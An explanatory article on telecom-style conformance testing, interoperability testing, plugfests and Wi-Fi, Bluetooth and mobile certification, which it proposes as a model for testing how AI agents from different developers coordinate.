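# Conformance testing and cross-vendor interoperability events as a model for AI agents

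## What conformance and interoperability testing are, and why AI agents raise the question

Conformance testing and interoperability testing are two ways to find out, before customers do, whether products from different makers will work together. A conformance test checks one product against a written standard. An interoperability test connects two or more products and checks whether they can complete a task together. The telecommunications industry has used both for decades. AI agents are a newer kind of software, built on learned models, that pursues a task by using tools and exchanging messages. Agents from different developers are beginning to interact, and these tests, or some version of them, might catch their failures too.

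In 1988, the Research Computing Center at the University of New Hampshire was testing equipment for its own network and found that products from two vendors would not work together, although both followed the Fiber Distributed Data Interface (FDDI), a standard for sending data over optical fibre. According to the university's interoperability laboratory, which began that year as a branch of the center, the center contacted both vendors, and after some debate they together traced the problem to differences between the draft and final versions of the FDDI specification (UNH-IOL, 2012). Presumably one company had built to the draft and the other to the final text, so an engineer who checked the first product against the draft would have found nothing wrong with it.

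### The basic terms

The FDDI specification is a standard, a document that sets out requirements. Each vendor's equipment is an implementation, a product that the vendor claims follows the standard. In a conformance test, a tester connects an implementation to a dedicated test system, sends it defined messages and compares its replies with the requirements. *Conformance Testing*, an explainer from IEEE, the engineers' professional body, describes the unit of this work as a test case, which checks one requirement under defined conditions and specifies in advance the output that a conforming product must give. A test suite is a fixed collection of test cases. A suite that was written from the final FDDI text and covered the clauses that had changed would probably have failed the equipment that followed the draft.

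The computing center ran something closer to an interoperability test. It had two real products and wanted to know whether they worked together.

*Achieving Technical Interoperability* (van der Veer and Wiles, 2008), written for the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), describes the different strengths of the two methods. In a conformance test, the tester fully controls one side of the exchange and can deliberately cause errors to see how the product handles them. In an interoperability test, the tester usually works through the interfaces the products offer their users, which gives less control and less information about what went wrong but covers the whole device. Passing an interoperability test gives confidence about the products that took part but guarantees nothing about a third vendor's product. Two products can also work together without either of them conforming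 to the standard.

To combine the two methods, ETSI advises testing the components first and then the system. As a rule of thumb, Van der Veer and Wiles favour conformance testing for protocols and low-level infrastructure, and put more emphasis on interoperability testing for services, applications and entire systems. AI agents belong to the second group. Conformance alone does not guarantee interoperability because, as IEEE notes, two manufacturers may resolve the same ambiguity in a standard differently.

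Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a product has met a programme's test requirements. With certified FDDI equipment on the market, the computing center could have asked each vendor for a certificate before buying. According to IEEE, the tests provide the technical evidence for certification, and the laboratory's accreditation, usually under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, provides a reason to trust the laboratory. The organisation that writes the tests need not be the one that certifies. ETSI, for example, writes test specifications for mobile handsets and leaves certification to outside schemes.

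A plugfest is an event at which several vendors test their products against each other, often before release. The two FDDI vendors' meeting was a small, unplanned plugfest. ETSI calls its events Plugtests and opens them to non-member companies, so competitors test side by side. According to van der Veer and Wiles, the main aim of these events is to validate the standard, since a failed connection may be caused by a fault in the standard rather than in either product. They argue that the members of a standards body can share the cost of a fairly cheap fix while the standard is still in development, or each company can pay for an expensive one later, "in full view of the market place".

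Failures of this sort still reach customers. In November 2025 IKEA announced inexpensive smart-home devices that use Matter, a standard meant to let devices work with any maker's platform, over a radio protocol called Thread. Android Authority reported in *IKEA's new smart home products have a big connection problem* (2026) that some of them would not connect to any platform, and that others connected and then dropped off the network. The evidence is patchy. In matter-smarthome's *Is the Thread Protocol Matter's Achilles Heel?*, a dozen of the products worked almost flawlessly in a test set-up, while a reporter at The Verge got only one of her six running. The possible causes include the device, a weak radio signal, the platform's software and user error.

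One weakness that matter-smarthome describes in the standard's early years did clearly come from combining products. Manufacturers had developed their first devices under laboratory conditions. Border routers link a Thread network to the rest of the home network, and the companies behind the big platforms had not considered what would happen when a house had border routers from different providers. Later versions of both specifications addressed this, though not every platform has adopted them. In a statement quoted by 9to5Mac, IKEA said the trouble occurred in "certain home environments" and that it was working on it with its platform partners and the alliance responsible for Matter.

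### Four levels of interoperability

Van der Veer and Wiles describe four levels of "working together", though they decline to define any of them strictly. To see how the levels differ, suppose a restaurant uses a purchasing agent from one developer and a flour wholesaler uses a sales agent from another. The restaurant's agent asks for forty kilos by Thursday, and the wholesaler's agent replies, "Thursday works."

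- Technical interoperability concerns the hardware, software and protocols that let machines communicate at all. Here it means that the messages arrive.
- Syntactical interoperability concerns data formats. The software at each end can pick out the quantity and the date.
- Semantic interoperability concerns the meaning of the content. "Thursday works" might be a booking, or it might be an offer that still needs a reply.
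- Organisational interoperability is the ability of whole organisations to exchange meaningful information across different systems, regions and cultures, and it depends on the other three levels. In the example, it includes whether the wholesaler's staff know that their agent has promised a van.

The ETSI paper covers only the technical level and, where appropriate, the syntactical one. That was a sensible limit in 2008. Van der Veer and Wiles describe semantic interoperability as a matter of human interpretation, and a laboratory that tests handsets has no reason to test how callers understand each other. When agents negotiate or delegate work, however, the interpretation happens inside the product. If the wholesaler's agent takes "by Thursday" to include Thursday evening and the restaurant's agent does not, the flour arrives too late even though no person has misunderstood anything. Agent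 protocols, which are standards for the messages that agents exchange with tools or with each other, can settle the technical and syntactical levels, but a test programme limited to those levels would not check whether agents interpret the messages the same way.

Van der Veer and Wiles also sort the symptoms of failure under three questions. "Where are you?" means the parties have lost contact, and "What did you say?" means one side cannot properly interpret a message. "Why did you do that?" means one party has done something completely unexpected, which they typically attribute to ambiguity, too much openness in a standard or badly designed interfaces. Ordinary language is about as open as an interface can get, so we should expect agents to produce many failures of the third kind.

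### Self-play and cross-play

Researchers who test how agents work with others distinguish self-play, in which an agent works with copies of itself or partners it trained with, from cross-play, in which it works with partners that other people developed independently.

Self-play is easy to arrange because a developer needs only its own product, but it inflates the results. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) points out that two copies of one model share habits of expression and tend to make the same mistakes. Changing the partner can greatly affect performance. In *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark built on a cooperative bomb-disposal game, success rates across 25 pairings of models ranged from 6.4% to 40.9%.

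How well these pairings work can depend partly on whose conventions the agents follow. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), two models had to agree on a route through a maze. A pair made up of o3, a strong model, and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did. In a sample exchange that gpt-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly copied its partner's message format and skipped its usual first step of establishing a shared description of the whole map. Both models come from OpenAI, so this does not test agents from different developers, but it does show a capable agent adapting to a partner and doing worse as a result.

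Self-play, in which a model works with a copy of itself, can partly show how it will work with other models. *The Collaboration Tax* contains a statistical model that predicts, from the shape of a conversation, how much a pair loses by working jointly. The researchers fitted it only on pairs of identical AI models, yet it still explained about 41% of the variation when they applied it to mixed pairs. Some of the problems between different models therefore also occur between copies, and a developer can find those in its own testing. The unexplained 59% is a fair argument for testing mixed pairs as well.

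### Miscoordination

The failure in the flour example is called miscoordination. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as agents failing to align their behaviour to achieve a clear objective they share. The paper distinguishes it from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate where people want them to compete. Strictly, the definition requires identical preferences over outcomes, but the paper extends it to cases with a large element of common interest. The flour example is such a case because the restaurant and the wholesaler both want the delivery to happen, even though they would disagree about the price.

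Suppose the restaurant's agent treats "Thursday works" as a completed booking and closes the task, while the wholesaler's agent treats it as an offer that lapses unless the buyer confirms, so no flour arrives. Each developer could have tested its agent thoroughly in self-play and missed this problem, because two copies of the same agent would have followed the same rule about confirmation.

Developers who test alone miss such faults for a general reason. In a two-player game of pure competition, such as chess, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does, so a developer can perfect a player without knowing whom it will meet. Games of common interest offer no such guarantee, because they often have several good solutions that are incompatible with each other. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road, and both score 1 if their choices are compatible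 and 0 if they are not. An agent that always keeps left scores 1 with a copy of itself, as does an agent that always keeps right. Together, the two score 0, although neither has a defect that its developer could have found alone.

Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers yield to an emergency vehicle by moving right, and another on Indian rules, which they gave as moving left. GPT-4 Vision turned simulated road scenes into text, and the two copies chose how to move as an ambulance came up behind them on a two-lane road. The copies blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for two unspecialised copies of GPT-3.5.

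This is more an illustration than a measurement. Hammond and colleagues gave the drivers clashing conventions on purpose, built both from one developer's model, and warn that the set-up may not reflect real vehicles with complex sensors and continuous control. The comparison also lacks a pairing of two American-trained drivers, which would have shown how much of the damage came from the clash of rules and how much from the fine-tuning itself.

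Hammond and colleagues largely accept that agents can coordinate by talking. If agents want the same thing and can communicate, one can announce its plan and the others can follow. They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as general capabilities improve. On their account, it remains a problem when agents must make split-second decisions, when communication takes too many resources, or when an agent does not recognise that there is anything to agree on, as in the flour order.

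Evidence also suggests that much of the loss occurs in the communication between agents. *The Collaboration Tax* separates the difficulty of piecing information together, which a single agent also faces, from the difficulty of coordinating with a partner. Coordination accounted for 80–86% of the total loss and was the larger part for all eleven models, even though each model was paired with a copy of itself. Changing the prompt recovered a substantial fraction of the coordination loss, which suggests that developers could easily fix some of the problems they find by testing agents together.

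Miscoordination is a safety risk because making each agent safe individually does not remove it. Hammond and colleagues argue that capable agents with very similar objectives, each faithful to its own user, can still produce disastrous outcomes when they interact. Of their three failure modes, miscoordination is also the best suited to a test with a pass mark, because when agents share a goal, a tester can define the best possible result and measure how far short they fell. If the goals differ, testers must first agree on what a good outcome is.

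Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that developers built and tested AI systems in isolation, although those systems would soon interact. They also thought that developers might need to coordinate their safety testing, and that commercial sensitivity could stand in the way. Research benchmarks with mixed pairs of models have appeared since, but they don't provide a way for competitors to test unreleased agents on each other. Telecommunications companies set up plugfests and certification schemes despite having competitors and trade secrets too. But the two FDDI vendors could settle their dispute by comparing two versions of a document, while the agents' developers may have no document to compare, because nobody wrote down what "Thursday works" commits an agent to.

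## Why two products that pass conformance tests can still fail together

A conformance test checks a product against the requirements in a document. Even when the document is good, two products can pass a test for every requirement and still fail when a customer connects them. The people who designed conformance testing knew this. ITU (1995), the International Telecommunication Union's edition of the first part of the testing standard ISO/IEC 9646, claims only that conformance testing makes products more likely to work together, and it recommends testing them together as well.

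### From a requirement to a verdict

ISO/IEC 9646 is a method for writing and running conformance tests, and contains no tests itself. ITU still lists the 1995 edition as in force, and van der Veer and Wiles reported in 2008 that nearly all of ETSI's conformance test suites followed the method.

Monkewich's *Conformance and Interoperability Testing* gives an example from ATM, a network technology that carries data in small units called cells. Each cell has a four-bit field for flow control. Equipment on a customer's premises must set this field to 0000. It can optionally alert its own management software when it counts ten or more non-zero fields within a set interval.

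The vendor fills in a questionnaire called the protocol implementation conformance statement, or PICS, which marks setting the field to zeros as mandatory and the alert as optional. The laboratory reads the answers before it connects anything, since a "no" on a mandatory item already shows that the product does not conform. It then uses the answers to pick the tests, so if the vendor answers "no" on the alert, the laboratory skips that test and the product can still pass. Another form supplies practical details such as network addresses. If a product supports a range of timer values, this form can also fix a single value, which most of the tests then use.

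A standards body usually writes the tests. For each requirement, it writes a test purpose, a short prose description of what the test should establish. For the alert, this might be "Check that the equipment alerts its management software when ten non-zero fields arrive within the interval." It then turns the purpose into a test case, with a verdict for each foreseen outcome. The test case for the alert would open a connection, send ten cells with non-zero fields, check for the alert, and close the connection so that the next test starts from a known state.

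Together, the cases form an abstract test suite, called abstract because it is written in a standard notation without reference to any particular test machine. Makers of test equipment compile it into an executable test suite for their own machines.

A pass means the laboratory saw evidence that the product meets the requirement and saw nothing invalid. A fail means the product broke the requirement or did something else that the standard forbids. If neither applies, the verdict is "inconclusive", for example if the equipment closed the connection for a legitimate reason before the tenth cell arrived. When the product does something the test does not provide for, the laboratory gives no verdict and records either an error in the test or an abnormal end to it. ITU also wants each test case to give the same result whenever a laboratory runs it, but concedes that complete suites do not always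 do so in practice.

### Replacing the test system with a product

ETSI's guide *Generic approach to interoperability testing* (EG 202 237, 2010) keeps most of this procedure but replaces the test system with another product. The product being tested is called the "equipment under test". Its partner is "qualified equipment", a product from a different supplier (or at least a different product line) that has already passed such tests. If the equipment under test passes the full range of tests, it becomes qualified equipment itself and keeps that status until its maker modifies it.

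Interoperability testing replaces the PICS with a statement of the functions, such as call transfer, that the product supports when it works with others. Test purposes are broader. One may require both that a call goes through and that the two people can hear each other, which ETSI admits might be too complex for a conformance test. The test cases are instructions that a person can follow, although a program can run them if the product has a suitable interface.

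ETSI's sample test of call transfer has twenty steps. User C calls User B, who presses a recall button, hears a dial tone and calls User A. While A and B talk, C must not hear them. After B hangs up, A and C must be able to hear each other. Eight of the steps are yes-or-no questions, none of them about the contents of a message, and one wrong answer fails the test.

A failed test does not necessarily mean that either telephone is at fault, because the network between them might have caused the failure. ETSI therefore tells testers to investigate every failure before they confirm it, and to run the test again if something other than the telephones caused it. It also distinguishes these tests from plugfests, which it considers valuable but generally not structured or repeatable enough for a certification scheme.

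### Control, observability and scope

Conformance testers control the exchange and use that control to test how a product handles errors. According to Monkewich, a product passes only if it responds correctly to valid messages, invalid messages, and "inopportune" messages, which are well formed but arrive at the wrong moment. Interoperability tests connect ordinary products, such as two telephones, which will not send each other malformed messages on request. ETSI's *Interoperability Testing* states that these tests cannot deliberately cause protocol errors or test how a product handles them. Two products could therefore pass every interoperability test and still crash when a third product sends them a damaged message.

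The conformance tester can also observe more, though not everything. In the ATM example, the tester sees every cell that crosses the network, but the alert travels inside the equipment, from one layer of software to another. ISO/IEC 9646 provides for an "upper tester" that watches the product from above, while a "lower tester" exchanges messages with it from below. Some products offer no access from above, so the laboratory can see the ten cells go in but may not be able to tell whether the alert came out. In the call-transfer test, if User C hears nothing after the transfer, the tester knows the transfer failed but not which message went wrong.

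An interoperability result covers only the products tested together, so full coverage would mean testing every pair. N products form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 for six products and 4,950 for a hundred. A conformance laboratory would test each of the hundred products once. ETSI does not ask for a new product to be tested with every piece of qualified equipment, and says only that success with more partners makes success with others more likely.

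### When both products conform

Suppose a standard requires a responder to answer a request within 10 seconds but allows a requester to give up after 5. One company builds a responder that answers at 8 seconds, and another builds a requester that gives up at 6. Both products follow the standard, but the requester gives up before the responder answers.

To test the responder, the laboratory sends a request, receives the answer at 8 seconds and records a pass. To test the requester, it sends no answer, sees the product time out at 6 seconds and records another pass. Both verdicts are correct, but when a customer connects the two products, the requester always times out two seconds before the answer arrives.

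The standard is at fault, not either company, because it lets a requester stop waiting before a responder has to answer. The fault is easy to miss because most pairs would still work. If response times were spread evenly from 0 to 10 seconds and waiting times evenly from 5 to 10, three pairs in four would succeed. An interoperability test of this pair would expose the problem at once if the testers sent the request in the right direction. If each product can play both roles, a request the other way may work. ETSI's sample list of telephone tests includes calls from A to B and from B to A.

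The two companies could also have found the problem by comparing their documents. ITU advises comparing two products' conformance statements before connecting them, along with the forms that record details such as timer values. It mentions timer length as something implementers may be free to choose. The comparison would have shown the mismatch between eight and six, but only if the vendors had recorded the values and were willing to show them to each other.

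Options in a standard cause a different kind of failure. Suppose the standard permits three ways of encoding a message and requires each product to use exactly one. If vendors choose independently and at random, two vendors will match one time in three, and three vendors will all match only one time in nine. Every product would still pass its conformance tests, because the laboratory runs the tests for the encoding declared in the vendor's protocol implementation conformance statement (PICS).

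Real vendors look at what their competitors do rather than choosing at random. If 80% of products used one encoding and the rest split evenly between the other two, a random pair would match 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). That is much better for most customers but hardly helps those who bought one of the unpopular products.

Ambiguous wording in a specification can lead two vendors to build different behavior, each believing the specification requires theirs. For example, a requirement to answer "within 10 seconds" could be counted from when the requester sends its message or from when the responder receives it. On a link with a one-second delay in each direction, a responder that follows the second reading can deliver its answer 12 seconds after the request, too late for a requester that waits 10. On a short cable in a laboratory, the two readings are practically the same, so both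 products would pass a test there.

In other cases the standard has no rule. Suppose the request is an order for goods, and the requester gives up at 6 seconds and sends it again. The standard gives the responder no way to know whether this is a repeat or a new order. A responder that fills both has broken no rule, and a laboratory has no requirement on which to base a test. The reply "Thursday works" in the flour example exposes the same kind of gap. Van der Veer and Wiles think the biggest single cause of failure is that implementers have to make design decisions without enough information, which they attribute partly to incomplete, unclear standards and poorly specified options.

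Van der Veer and Wiles also describe systems that work exactly as designed but fail because people use them for something else. A 10-second limit may suit two offices that exchange documents but be useless at a shop till with a queue. Vendors who adapt the standard for tills will probably shorten the limit by different amounts. Van der Veer and Wiles consider trouble highly likely when individual implementers decide such changes. Systems built from several organisations' standards carry a similar risk, because each standard may be sound but nobody has written down how the options in one affect the others.

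### When a product passes without conforming

In the cases so far, the products conformed to the standard. A product can also pass its tests and still violate the standard, because no laboratory tests everything. A protocol with only twenty independent yes-or-no options has 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million. ITU says that complexity makes exhaustive testing impractical for most protocols, and that testing can detect errors but not show that there are none. It also excludes performance and reliability from conformance testing.

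Some requirements go untested because the laboratory cannot observe or trigger the behaviour, as with the hidden alert. ISO/IEC 9646 allows deeper tests, in which an engineer might, for example, use a product's own debugging tools to force it into a "busy" state. But these tests are specific to the product and not standardised, and ITU considers them unsuitable for judging whether a product conforms overall. They are more useful for diagnosing failures.

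Tests can also be wrong. If the timing test mistakenly allowed 12 seconds instead of 10, a responder that answers at 11 would pass, then fail with a requester that waits exactly 10. Such an error may last a long time, because vendors have good reason to complain when a correct product fails but may never find out that a faulty one has passed. ETSI tries to catch these errors by testing the tests. In the most rigorous schemes, such as those for mobile handsets, its engineers run each test on more than one test platform and against products from several suppliers. Van der Veer and Wiles estimate that full validation adds up to 40% to the cost of the test specifications.

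### When two products share an error

The opposite case, in which products work together because they are wrong in the same way, is harder to notice. Suppose each message begins with a four-byte header that gives the message's length, and the standard requires that length to include the header. Two vendors overlook this and count only the body. For a body of 100 bytes, the first product writes 100 instead of 104. The second reads 100, collects 100 bytes and has the whole message, so their interoperability test succeeds.

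A third vendor's product follows the standard. When it reads a length of 100, it subtracts the four bytes of the header, collects 96 bytes of the body, and treats the body's last four bytes as the start of the next message. In the other direction, it correctly writes 104, and the other product waits for four more bytes that never come. A customer who owns all three products will probably blame the third, although it is the only one without a fault.

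Monkewich warns that engineers can make two non-conformant products work together "by destroying interoperation with all other systems". This can happen by accident at the start of a new technology, when no qualified equipment exists. Under ETSI's guide, the first products are then tested against each other, and all of them become qualified equipment if they succeed. The two products with the length error would qualify, and the correct third product would fail against both. ETSI strongly recommends conformance tests before this stage. In this example, a conformance test of the header would have failed both products before they were tested together.

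Two products can work together without both conforming to the standard, as the length error shows, so conformance is not always the necessary condition that ITU calls it. ITU's claim better describes a market where a vendor's product has to work with dozens of others whose makers the vendor has never dealt with.

### Profiles and combined testing

A profile is a document that narrows a standard's options to a set that all parties agree to support. In the encoding example, a profile could require every product to use the first encoding, which would raise the chance of a match from one in three to certainty. It could also fix the timing rules by requiring responders to answer within 4 seconds, which leaves a second for network delay before any requester may give up. Any product that conforms to a profile should also conform to the underlying standard, since the profile only removes choices.

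A less drastic profile might require support for at least two of the three encodings. Any two products would then share at least one, because two pairs chosen from three always overlap. They would still need a rule for agreeing on which to use.

Profiles also change the tests. Each profile comes with a list that restricts the answers a vendor may give in the PICS, so the vendor may have to support a feature that the standard leaves optional. Test authors adapt the standard's existing suite by setting its parameters to suit the profile, replacing some cases and adding others. ITU provides for added cases that test requirements from more than one standard together, which could catch some of the failures caused by interactions between standards.

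The benefit depends on everyone choosing the same profile. If one group of vendors adopts a profile with the first encoding and another group adopts one with the second, products will work together within each group but not across the two. A profile also can't remove an ambiguity that its writers haven't noticed. An ETSI contributor to Pipeline argues that the options in a standard should not cause interoperability problems at all, which would reduce the need for profiles. Van der Veer and Wiles list poor handling of options among the common faults of standards, but they still recommend profiles where appropriate.

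Combined testing addresses some of the remaining problems. Many certification schemes require conformance tests before interoperability tests, but ETSI's guide also describes a way to do some of both at once. Two products carry out a task while a monitor on the connection between them records the messages and checks them against the standard. In one version, people run the tasks by hand and software checks the messages, which Van der Veer and Wiles consider an economical way to test large networks.

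With a monitor in place, the testers would see the two products with the length error complete their task, but with the wrong number in every header. The monitor checks only the messages that the products exchange, so ETSI does not treat a clean record as full proof of conformance. The monitor is most useful when a task fails. If one product sent an invalid message, its maker has a bug to fix. If every message was valid and on time, as with the 8-second answer and the 6-second wait, the vendors should take the problem to the group that wrote the standard.

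## How Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile phones are certified

A new smartphone contains at least three radios, one each for Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and the mobile network. Each has its own standard and certification programme. Suppose a small company wants to sell its first phone in the United States. For Wi-Fi, an outside laboratory will connect the phone to other companies' equipment. For Bluetooth, the company may need to submit only a form and a payment. For the mobile network, it has to satisfy a programme that the network operators set up.

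### Wi-Fi

The Wi-Fi Alliance, a non-profit association of companies, has run its certification programme since March 2000. IEEE writes the underlying radio standard, 802.11. The Alliance writes the test plans and decides which products pass, but the testing is done by independent laboratories that it has trained and examined. The Wi-Fi Alliance's *Certification Overview* (2020), a set of slides for applicants, lists eighteen of these laboratories, most of them in Asia.

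The company must first join the Wi-Fi Alliance, whose *Membership* page lists dues of $25,000 a year, or $7,725 for a small business on introductory terms. The company then registers the phone, chooses a laboratory and sends it two samples. Under the Alliance's *Certification Process Overview* (2020), the company's engineers may watch the tests but may not change the phone once testing begins. If the phone fails, they can modify it and pay for another attempt, as many times as they need. The Alliance's own staff review the laboratory's results before granting a certificate.

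The laboratory connects the phone to a test bed, a set of equipment that the Wi-Fi Alliance has chosen and configured, and the phone must work with every item in it. Members can offer their own products for the test bed, so an applicant's phone may be tested with competitors' products. The test bed can also include equipment that people don't own. When the Alliance launched certification for 802.11ac, an earlier generation of Wi-Fi, the test equipment included chipsets and reference architectures, according to Internet News' *Wi-Fi Alliance Launches 802.11ac Certification Program* (2013).

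The laboratory also measures some aspects of performance and checks some of the phone's behaviour against the published specifications, so the programme combines interoperability and conformance testing. To speed up the tests, the company loads a control program onto the phone so the laboratory's software can operate it. Aruba, which makes Wi-Fi access points, counts more than 100 mandatory criteria for one that supports Wi-Fi 6.

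Two devices can both comply with a standard and still fail to communicate, because the standard itself may be at fault, as with the 8-second answer and the 6-second wait. CommScope's *What is WI-FI CERTIFIED™ and the Wi-Fi Alliance?*, a vendor's blog post, overlooks this when it says that an access point isn't fully compliant if a standards-compliant device can't talk to it. The Alliance doesn't need to settle which is at fault, because if a phone fails with one item in the test bed, the phone's maker has to fix the problem or go without a certificate. The test bed equipment therefore serves as a set of golden units, the trusted devices against which testers judge everything else, and an applicant has to accommodate that equipment's particular behavior as well as the standard.

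According to the Alliance's slides, half of all products need a second round of testing. That is surprisingly high, since members can buy the same test beds and get the same software free to practise with. Aruba, for example, builds a similar test bed and runs every test in advance. Some of the failures are probably not incompatibilities, because a product can also fail for transferring data too slowly. Even so, the figure suggests that the laboratories find many problems that the makers missed. In the Alliance's sample timeline, a product that needs two rounds takes just over seven weeks from first contact to certificate, including two weeks for the company to fix what the laboratory found.

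Since January 2026 the Wi-Fi Alliance has charged $750 for each new product, down from $5,000 for the full laboratory route. The laboratory's own charges are extra. A company with only one phone to certify now pays far more for membership than for the Alliance's product fee.

The Alliance enforces these rules through a trademark. Only a member with a certified product may use the words "Wi-Fi CERTIFIED" and the matching logo, or call the product "Wi-Fi compliant" or "Wi-Fi interoperable". Anyone may use the plain name "Wi-Fi", and the Wi-Fi Alliance's *Brand Style Guide* (2023) offers makers of uncertified products a free logo. Our company could therefore skip the programme, print "Wi-Fi" on the box and sell the phone. The strength of the sanction depends on how much buyers care about the word "certified", and companies that buy thousands of devices probably care a lot, while people who buy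 one probably care little. Even so, in a text republished in Wi-Fi NOW's *Breaking News*, the Alliance counts more than 85,000 certifications since 2000.

### Bluetooth

The Bluetooth Special Interest Group (SIG), the industry association that owns the Bluetooth name and logos, calls its certification programme "qualification". According to the SIG's *QUICK START guide*, every Bluetooth product must go through qualification, which can take as little as ten minutes.

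The process can be so quick because the SIG looks at a product's Bluetooth design (the part that implements the specifications) and lets companies reuse designs. Suppose our company buys a complete Bluetooth design that another member has already qualified, and puts it in the phone unchanged. The company enters the design's reference number, describes the phone, pays the fee and signs a set of declarations, but submits no test results. Under the current rules, set out in the Bluetooth SIG's *Qualification Program Reference Document* (2025), the company is responsible for the phone's compliance, and the design's supplier can't complete the process on its behalf.

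The phone might instead combine a radio chip from one supplier with Bluetooth software from another. If both designs are already qualified, the rules don't require an interoperability test of the two together, although ITU would have the vendors run one. An online tool compares the features that each supplier declared and checks that each part has every feature the other depends on. If the company adds a third design, such as one for audio, it must run interoperability tests on the specifications that this design brings in.

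A company that develops a new design must have it tested. It fills in a statement of supported features, Bluetooth's equivalent of the PICS, and the online tool generates a test plan from the answers. An accredited facility must run the tests of the lowest layers, including the radio, though a manufacturer can use its own facility if the SIG recognises it. The company can run the tests of the higher layers itself or hire anyone to do so. Many of these tests require a test system that has passed the SIG's validation process, but for others the company can devise its own set-up.

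The SIG also recommends, but does not require, some interoperability tests for situations that no specification directly covers. These tests might catch gaps like the one in the earlier example, where a responder could not tell a repeated order from a new one.

The SIG then reviews the documents, checking among other things that the test reports are valid and that the product matches the configuration the company declared. It approves most submissions within one business day, so this is a check of paperwork. If a company can't pass because of an error in the test, it can ask for a waiver, which then covers every member with the same problem.

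So Bluetooth qualification relies heavily on the vendor's own declaration. The evidence may be as good as an outside laboratory's if the vendor is careful, but a careless vendor can also submit a pass from a test that no outsider observed. The SIG's main protection is its ability to check the evidence later. Companies must keep their test logs and other records until at least a year after they stop selling the product, and show them to the SIG on request.

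The fees follow the same approach. Under the Bluetooth SIG's *Dues and fees* (2026), in force since March, our company can join for free and pay $12,000 to qualify its phone. Further products with the same unmodified design cost nothing more. A company that fails its first audit pays nothing if it resolves the problem within 45 days. The charge rises to $6,000 after that and to $12,000 after suspension, which is no more than the price of a qualification.

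These charges alone might not deter some companies, but a company that skipped qualification would presumably also put at risk its licences to use the SIG's patents, copyrights and trademarks, because the agreements that grant them refer to the qualification process. Our company could sell an uncertified Wi-Fi phone with the word "Wi-Fi" on the box, but it is not free to use the word "Bluetooth" in the same way.

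### The mobile network

Two programmes, PTCRB and the Global Certification Forum (GCF), certify phones for mobile networks. Wireless operators set up PTCRB in 1997 to check that devices met second-generation (2G) network standards. According to PTCRB's *About* page, it now covers 4G and 5G, and CTIA Certification, an arm of the American wireless trade association, administers it. PTCRB issued version 4.1 of its programme rules in December 2025 (PTCRB, 2025). GCF (2026) reported that a record 106 manufacturers put products through its certification in 2025, up from 90 in 2024 according to SecurityWorldMarket's *GCF report reveals record number of device certifications* (2026). GCF has also been moving into private networks and satellite services, according to its *Press Release* page.

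For the American market, our company files a request with PTCRB and picks a primary laboratory. The laboratory selects the required tests based on the phone's capabilities, runs them and files the results. The company pays CTIA, which checks that the phone meets all the requirements and issues the certificate. Bluetooth lets manufacturers test in their own facilities, but PTCRB requires its laboratories to be independent of manufacturers and uses ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation to establish their independence.

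The tests come largely from 3GPP, a partnership of standards organisations, industry associations and companies that writes the specifications for mobile networks. According to Van der Veer and Wiles, by 2008 ETSI had written 12 test suites for 3GPP. They contained about 1,000 test cases, with 600 for networks that separate the two directions of traffic by frequency and 400 for networks that separate them by time. ETSI released updated suites every three weeks. The work took about 90 person-months a year. 3GPP paid for two thirds, and companies contributed the rest free of charge.

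GCF, PTCRB or a similar group was responsible for validating each test case on several makers' test equipment. If one equipment maker has misread the specification, a phone will pass on that maker's machine and fail on another's, and the group can investigate the disagreement before any manufacturer's certificate depends on the test case. At PTCRB the laboratories still validate test cases together. Without this step, a manufacturer could choose the laboratory whose equipment was easiest to pass.

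PTCRB's strength comes from the network operators. Its governing plenary includes makers of phones, chips and test equipment, but according to PTCRB's *Working Groups* page, the plenary takes direction from a group made up only of operators, whose co-chairs work for AT&T and T-Mobile. *Trump mobile t1 phone ptcrb certification t mobile*, a news report on Trump Mobile's then-upcoming phone, called the certificate "essentially a requirement" for any phone launching in the United States and described it as a first step towards approval for the major networks and towards receiving IMEI numbers, which identify individual phones.

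An uncertified Wi-Fi phone can still connect to its owner's router, but a mobile phone is of little use if the operators refuse it, and operators are also large buyers and sellers of phones. They have good reason to insist on certification, because one bad model can disrupt the network for other customers as well as for the person who bought it. Van der Veer and Wiles point out that errors in messages can cause devices to retransmit, and that when many devices do this over limited bandwidth, users may have to wait for access.

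### When the product changes

Suppose that six months after launch, our company updates the phone's operating system and changes the software that runs the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth radios. The certificates came from tests of the old version.

A Wi-Fi certificate lasts for the life of the product, but the maker must report software revisions and have the product tested again after a "material" change. In its 2020 slides, the Wi-Fi Alliance counted a change of firmware, driver or operating system as grounds for recertification at an authorised laboratory. Its *QuickTrack Qualified Solution Policy* (2022) lets a manufacturer start from a set of components that has already passed full testing and test only its own changes, in its own laboratory if it prefers. This lighter testing is enough for a new operating system or antenna. New firmware or a new driver may require the full tests again, although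 the Alliance can allow the lighter ones.

The QuickTrack tool is conformance testing software that runs on an ordinary laptop. It allows a phone to keep its certificate after a change of operating system without being tested again with other companies' equipment. This saves a lot of time, and the earlier tests of the components still provide some assurance. But a conformance test may miss a change that complies with the standard yet causes problems with a particular brand of router. If customers report that a certified product doesn't work with others and the maker fails to resolve the problem to the Alliance's satisfaction, the Alliance revokes the certificate. It may also withdraw approval from the underlying components, which would stop other manufacturers from building new certified products on them.

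The company can get a derivative certificate without laboratory tests for a new model with exactly the same Wi-Fi parts. NXP's *Wi-Fi Alliance Derivative Certification Process* (2025), a chip maker's guide for its customers, says the new product must have the same silicon, operating system and firmware as the original. A phone in a new colour would qualify, but the phone with the new operating system would not.

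Bluetooth lets the vendor decide more about what to retest. If the update changes the list of supported features, the company must rerun every mandatory test in the plan that the tool generates. If it changes the Bluetooth software but not the list, the company uses "good engineering practices" to decide which tests the change affects, and may reuse old results for the rest. A fix for dropped connections could fall into this second group. The choice of tests then depends largely on whether the engineers who wrote the fix can foresee what else it might disrupt, and they are not always the best judges of that. Changes outside the Bluetooth design, such as a new case, need no new tests if the company judges that they don't affect compliance.

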